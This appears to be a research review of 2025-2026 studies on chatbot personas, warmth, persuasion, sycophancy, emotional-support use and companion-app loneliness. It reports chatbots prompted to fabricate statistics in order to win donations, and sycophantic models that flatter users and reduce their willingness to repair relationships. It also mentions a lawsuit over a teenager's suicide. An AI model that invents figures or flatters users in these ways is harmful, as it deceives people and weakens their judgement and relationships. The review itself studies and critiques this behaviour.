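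The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the persona. People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. In a second study, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and came back about a month later. The emotional group's emotional health was no different from theirs, while the policy group's was 0.09 standard deviations higher. The paper gives that last figure an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on it, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The gap between the topics may therefore reflect a mild benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing emotions. However, Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random.

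The persona had its largest effects on what people believed about the chatbot. Participants who used relationship-seeking versions rated theirs 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average was still on the tool side. They were also more likely to think that AI systems in general seem conscious (11 points) and really are conscious (4.9 points), though a single conversation had no clear effect on the belief that they really are. The effect extended to AI systems that participants had not talked to, although it is unsurprising that a model which claims to have had experiences makes people more likely to believe that models have them.

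The trial is a limited guide to companion apps. Participants were paid to talk for a few minutes on weekdays, while the users researchers worry about most choose to talk for hours. A general sample of adults also includes few people in crisis.

### Warmth and the decision to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly tested how much people rely on a chatbot's answers. In the study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each person, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

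In one experiment, participants talked to either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both gave wrong answers half the time, so the experiment separates the effect of a chatbot's manner from that of its accuracy. Whether participants checked the answers depended mainly on the person, especially on how much they already trusted chatbots, and not directly on the chatbot's warmth. Some checked every answer, and others never checked. But participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

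This is over-reliance in the strict sense. Together with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, it suggests that warmth can both make a model wrong more often and make people more likely to accept its mistakes. However, nobody has measured both effects in one experiment, and six obscure trivia questions are a small basis for a general rule.

Access to the web did not solve the problem. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. They chose whether and how to check, so the difference may partly reflect who they were rather than the information they found.

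People can also follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session. Two to three weeks later, following it had brought no measurable gain in wellbeing.

### Eight fundraisers and ten euros

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give GPT-4o eight personalities, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 participants spent three minutes with one version of the chatbot as it raised money for a fictional wildlife charity. They then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

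Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots tended to receive more than optimistic ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This result was borderline (p = 0.05), and the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

The personalities had clearer effects on people's opinions of the chatbot and on their mood. Participants rated pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence, and were in a worse mood after talking to them.

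These findings are hard to reconcile with the pattern across all participants, whose donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust and €0.92 higher for each extra point of competence. Based on those figures, pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less than optimistic ones, but they tended to raise more. Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimism may make people feel bad and so more willing to comply. However, people in a better mood gave more in their data, which counts against this explanation. A simpler possibility is that generous people both trust fundraisers and give them money, so changing how much people trust the chatbot need not change what they give.

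Participants' trust in the rational chatbots did not match the chatbots' reliability. They rated the rational chatbots 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones, and the rational ones used many more numbers. But the prompt had told every chatbot to make up realistic data or stories, so participants were giving the rational ones credit for invented statistics.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of authority. In a separate check, most people recognised optimism and pessimism, but only about a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive. Authority might matter more in a chatbot that expressed it clearly.

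### Letting users choose

Some products let users adjust the persona. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. The settings went into GPT-4.1's prompt with every message. Each person had three conversations, about coping with stress, making sense of a nightmare, and leading a difficult team.

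The average trust score rose from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 after it, a gain of 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.40). The gain is unlikely to be chance, but the study doesn't show that the sliders caused it, because the first score measured trust in automation in general and the second measured trust in this chatbot. People may trust a chatbot more than they trust machines in general after three pleasant conversations with it. To show that choosing the persona increases trust, the study would have needed a control group who used the same chatbot with a fixed persona.

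In all three conversations, the trait that most people ended up setting highest was serviceability (readiness to help). People also changed their minds as they went along, and most of those discussing the nightmare turned traits up and then down again in response to the chatbot's replies. This suggests that one fixed persona won't suit every task, even for the same user.

People may also prefer a persona that resembles them. UX Magazine's *your users know its a machine* describes three experiments with about 100 people each, in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to adopt psychological profiles. Participants knew they were talking to a program with no real personality, but still got on better with the versions whose traits matched their own. The experiments did not measure whether the persona was useful to them.

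A preference for agreement does clearer harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a language model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured success by trust or return visits would have chosen the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

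Kirk and colleagues set their persona by steering, while Genç and colleagues and Jayasiriwardene and colleagues used prompts. None of the three tested a persona made by distillation, the method that Maiya and colleagues used. The choice of method may make little difference in a three-minute chat, because users see only the replies, but it could matter more over weeks. A distilled persona might stay in character when a prompted one would drift, and it might bring side effects such as weaker general knowledge or needless apologies.

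### What users report

People who turn to chatbots for emotional support often say it helps. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries, and on average 29% had used a chatbot this way. About half of these users wanted help with stress and anxiety, 41% wanted to process emotions, and 18% wanted company when they were lonely. On a five-point scale, they gave the highest ratings to round-the-clock availability (4.26), low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.10).

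The first two benefits, low cost and availability at any hour, do not depend on persona, because a blunt chatbot offers them equally. Freedom from judgement may depend more on the chatbot's manner, and users would presumably lose it if the persona mocked them.

Estimates of how common such use is vary widely. In the same survey, 59% of British respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, while Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Their figure is probably more reliable because they matched their sample to the census by age, gender and race.

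Among the 1,343 users in the survey on trust, those who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to trust it more, as did those who thought it was private and adapted to them. Trust mattered less to older people and those of lower social status, who used chatbots for the practical benefits whether or not they trusted them. These are associations from a single questionnaire, so people may also come to see a chatbot as humanlike because they already trust it.

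In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, leaving out purely role-play histories. Coders looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm linked to the relationship with the AI. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one of the harms in 10.5% (12 histories).

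The first figure is less alarming than it may seem. The behaviour shown by the most users was treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". The behaviour found in the most messages was telling it about one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. Fewer than 10% of users' messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and 61% of those messages came from five people's histories. Only five users said they didn't need to talk to other people.

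The most common harms were negative emotions, in eight chat histories, and dependency, in six. The harm figure could be too high or too low for users in general, because coders could not see anything that happened away from the chat, such as a neglected friendship, and people who agree to donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

In eight histories, users became upset when the AI did not keep to its role. One person told Replika that their spouse had been unfaithful, and it replied by asking for the user's name. The user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once". A companion that slips out of character at such a moment can hurt someone who has come to rely on it, so a stable persona has some value for users as well as developers.

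The most serious reported cases are too rare for any of these studies to measure. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from offline activities and died by suicide. An average effect near zero among 2,000 adults provides almost no evidence about the risk to a vulnerable child.

### Companion use and loneliness

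In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% said they had an AI companion, and that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too.

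Lonely people have more reason to try a companion chatbot, and something else, such as an illness or a move to a new city, could cause both the loneliness and the use, so we can't conclude that the chatbots made their users lonely.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. If 30% of the lonely teenagers and 10% of the others try a companion chatbot, 60 users will be lonely and 80 will not. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, 43% of users will be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. If it instead cures the loneliness of 15 of the 60 and makes no one else lonely, users will still be about twice as likely to be lonely as non-users (32% against 16%).

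SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that, in a *Nature Human Behaviour* study of companion users, the people who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. It treats this as a sign that confiding in a chatbot makes wellbeing worse, but the link could also arise because people in distress have more to confide.

Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and more loneliness also predicted more use later. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because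 lonely people seek company. A third cause could still affect use first and loneliness a few months later.

Experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. Moen also reports that in short experiments, one session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, but the relief may not last. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Some chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and some wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely, while the companion did no better than the journal, though apparently no worse.

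This fits the UK trial, where a friendly persona temporarily improved people's mood but left their social health unchanged. It also suggests that the right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise do. A companion that doesn't reduce loneliness does little harm if it replaces an evening of television, but considerable harm if it replaces a conversation with a friend.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have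 affected how they described their feelings but less obviously explains the extra meetings.

Most of these people (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not company. Several said that during the break they asked other people for help they would normally have sought from the AI. If the loneliness arises because the chatbot replaces such requests, it depends on the chatbot being useful, and making its persona less friendly would do little to prevent it.
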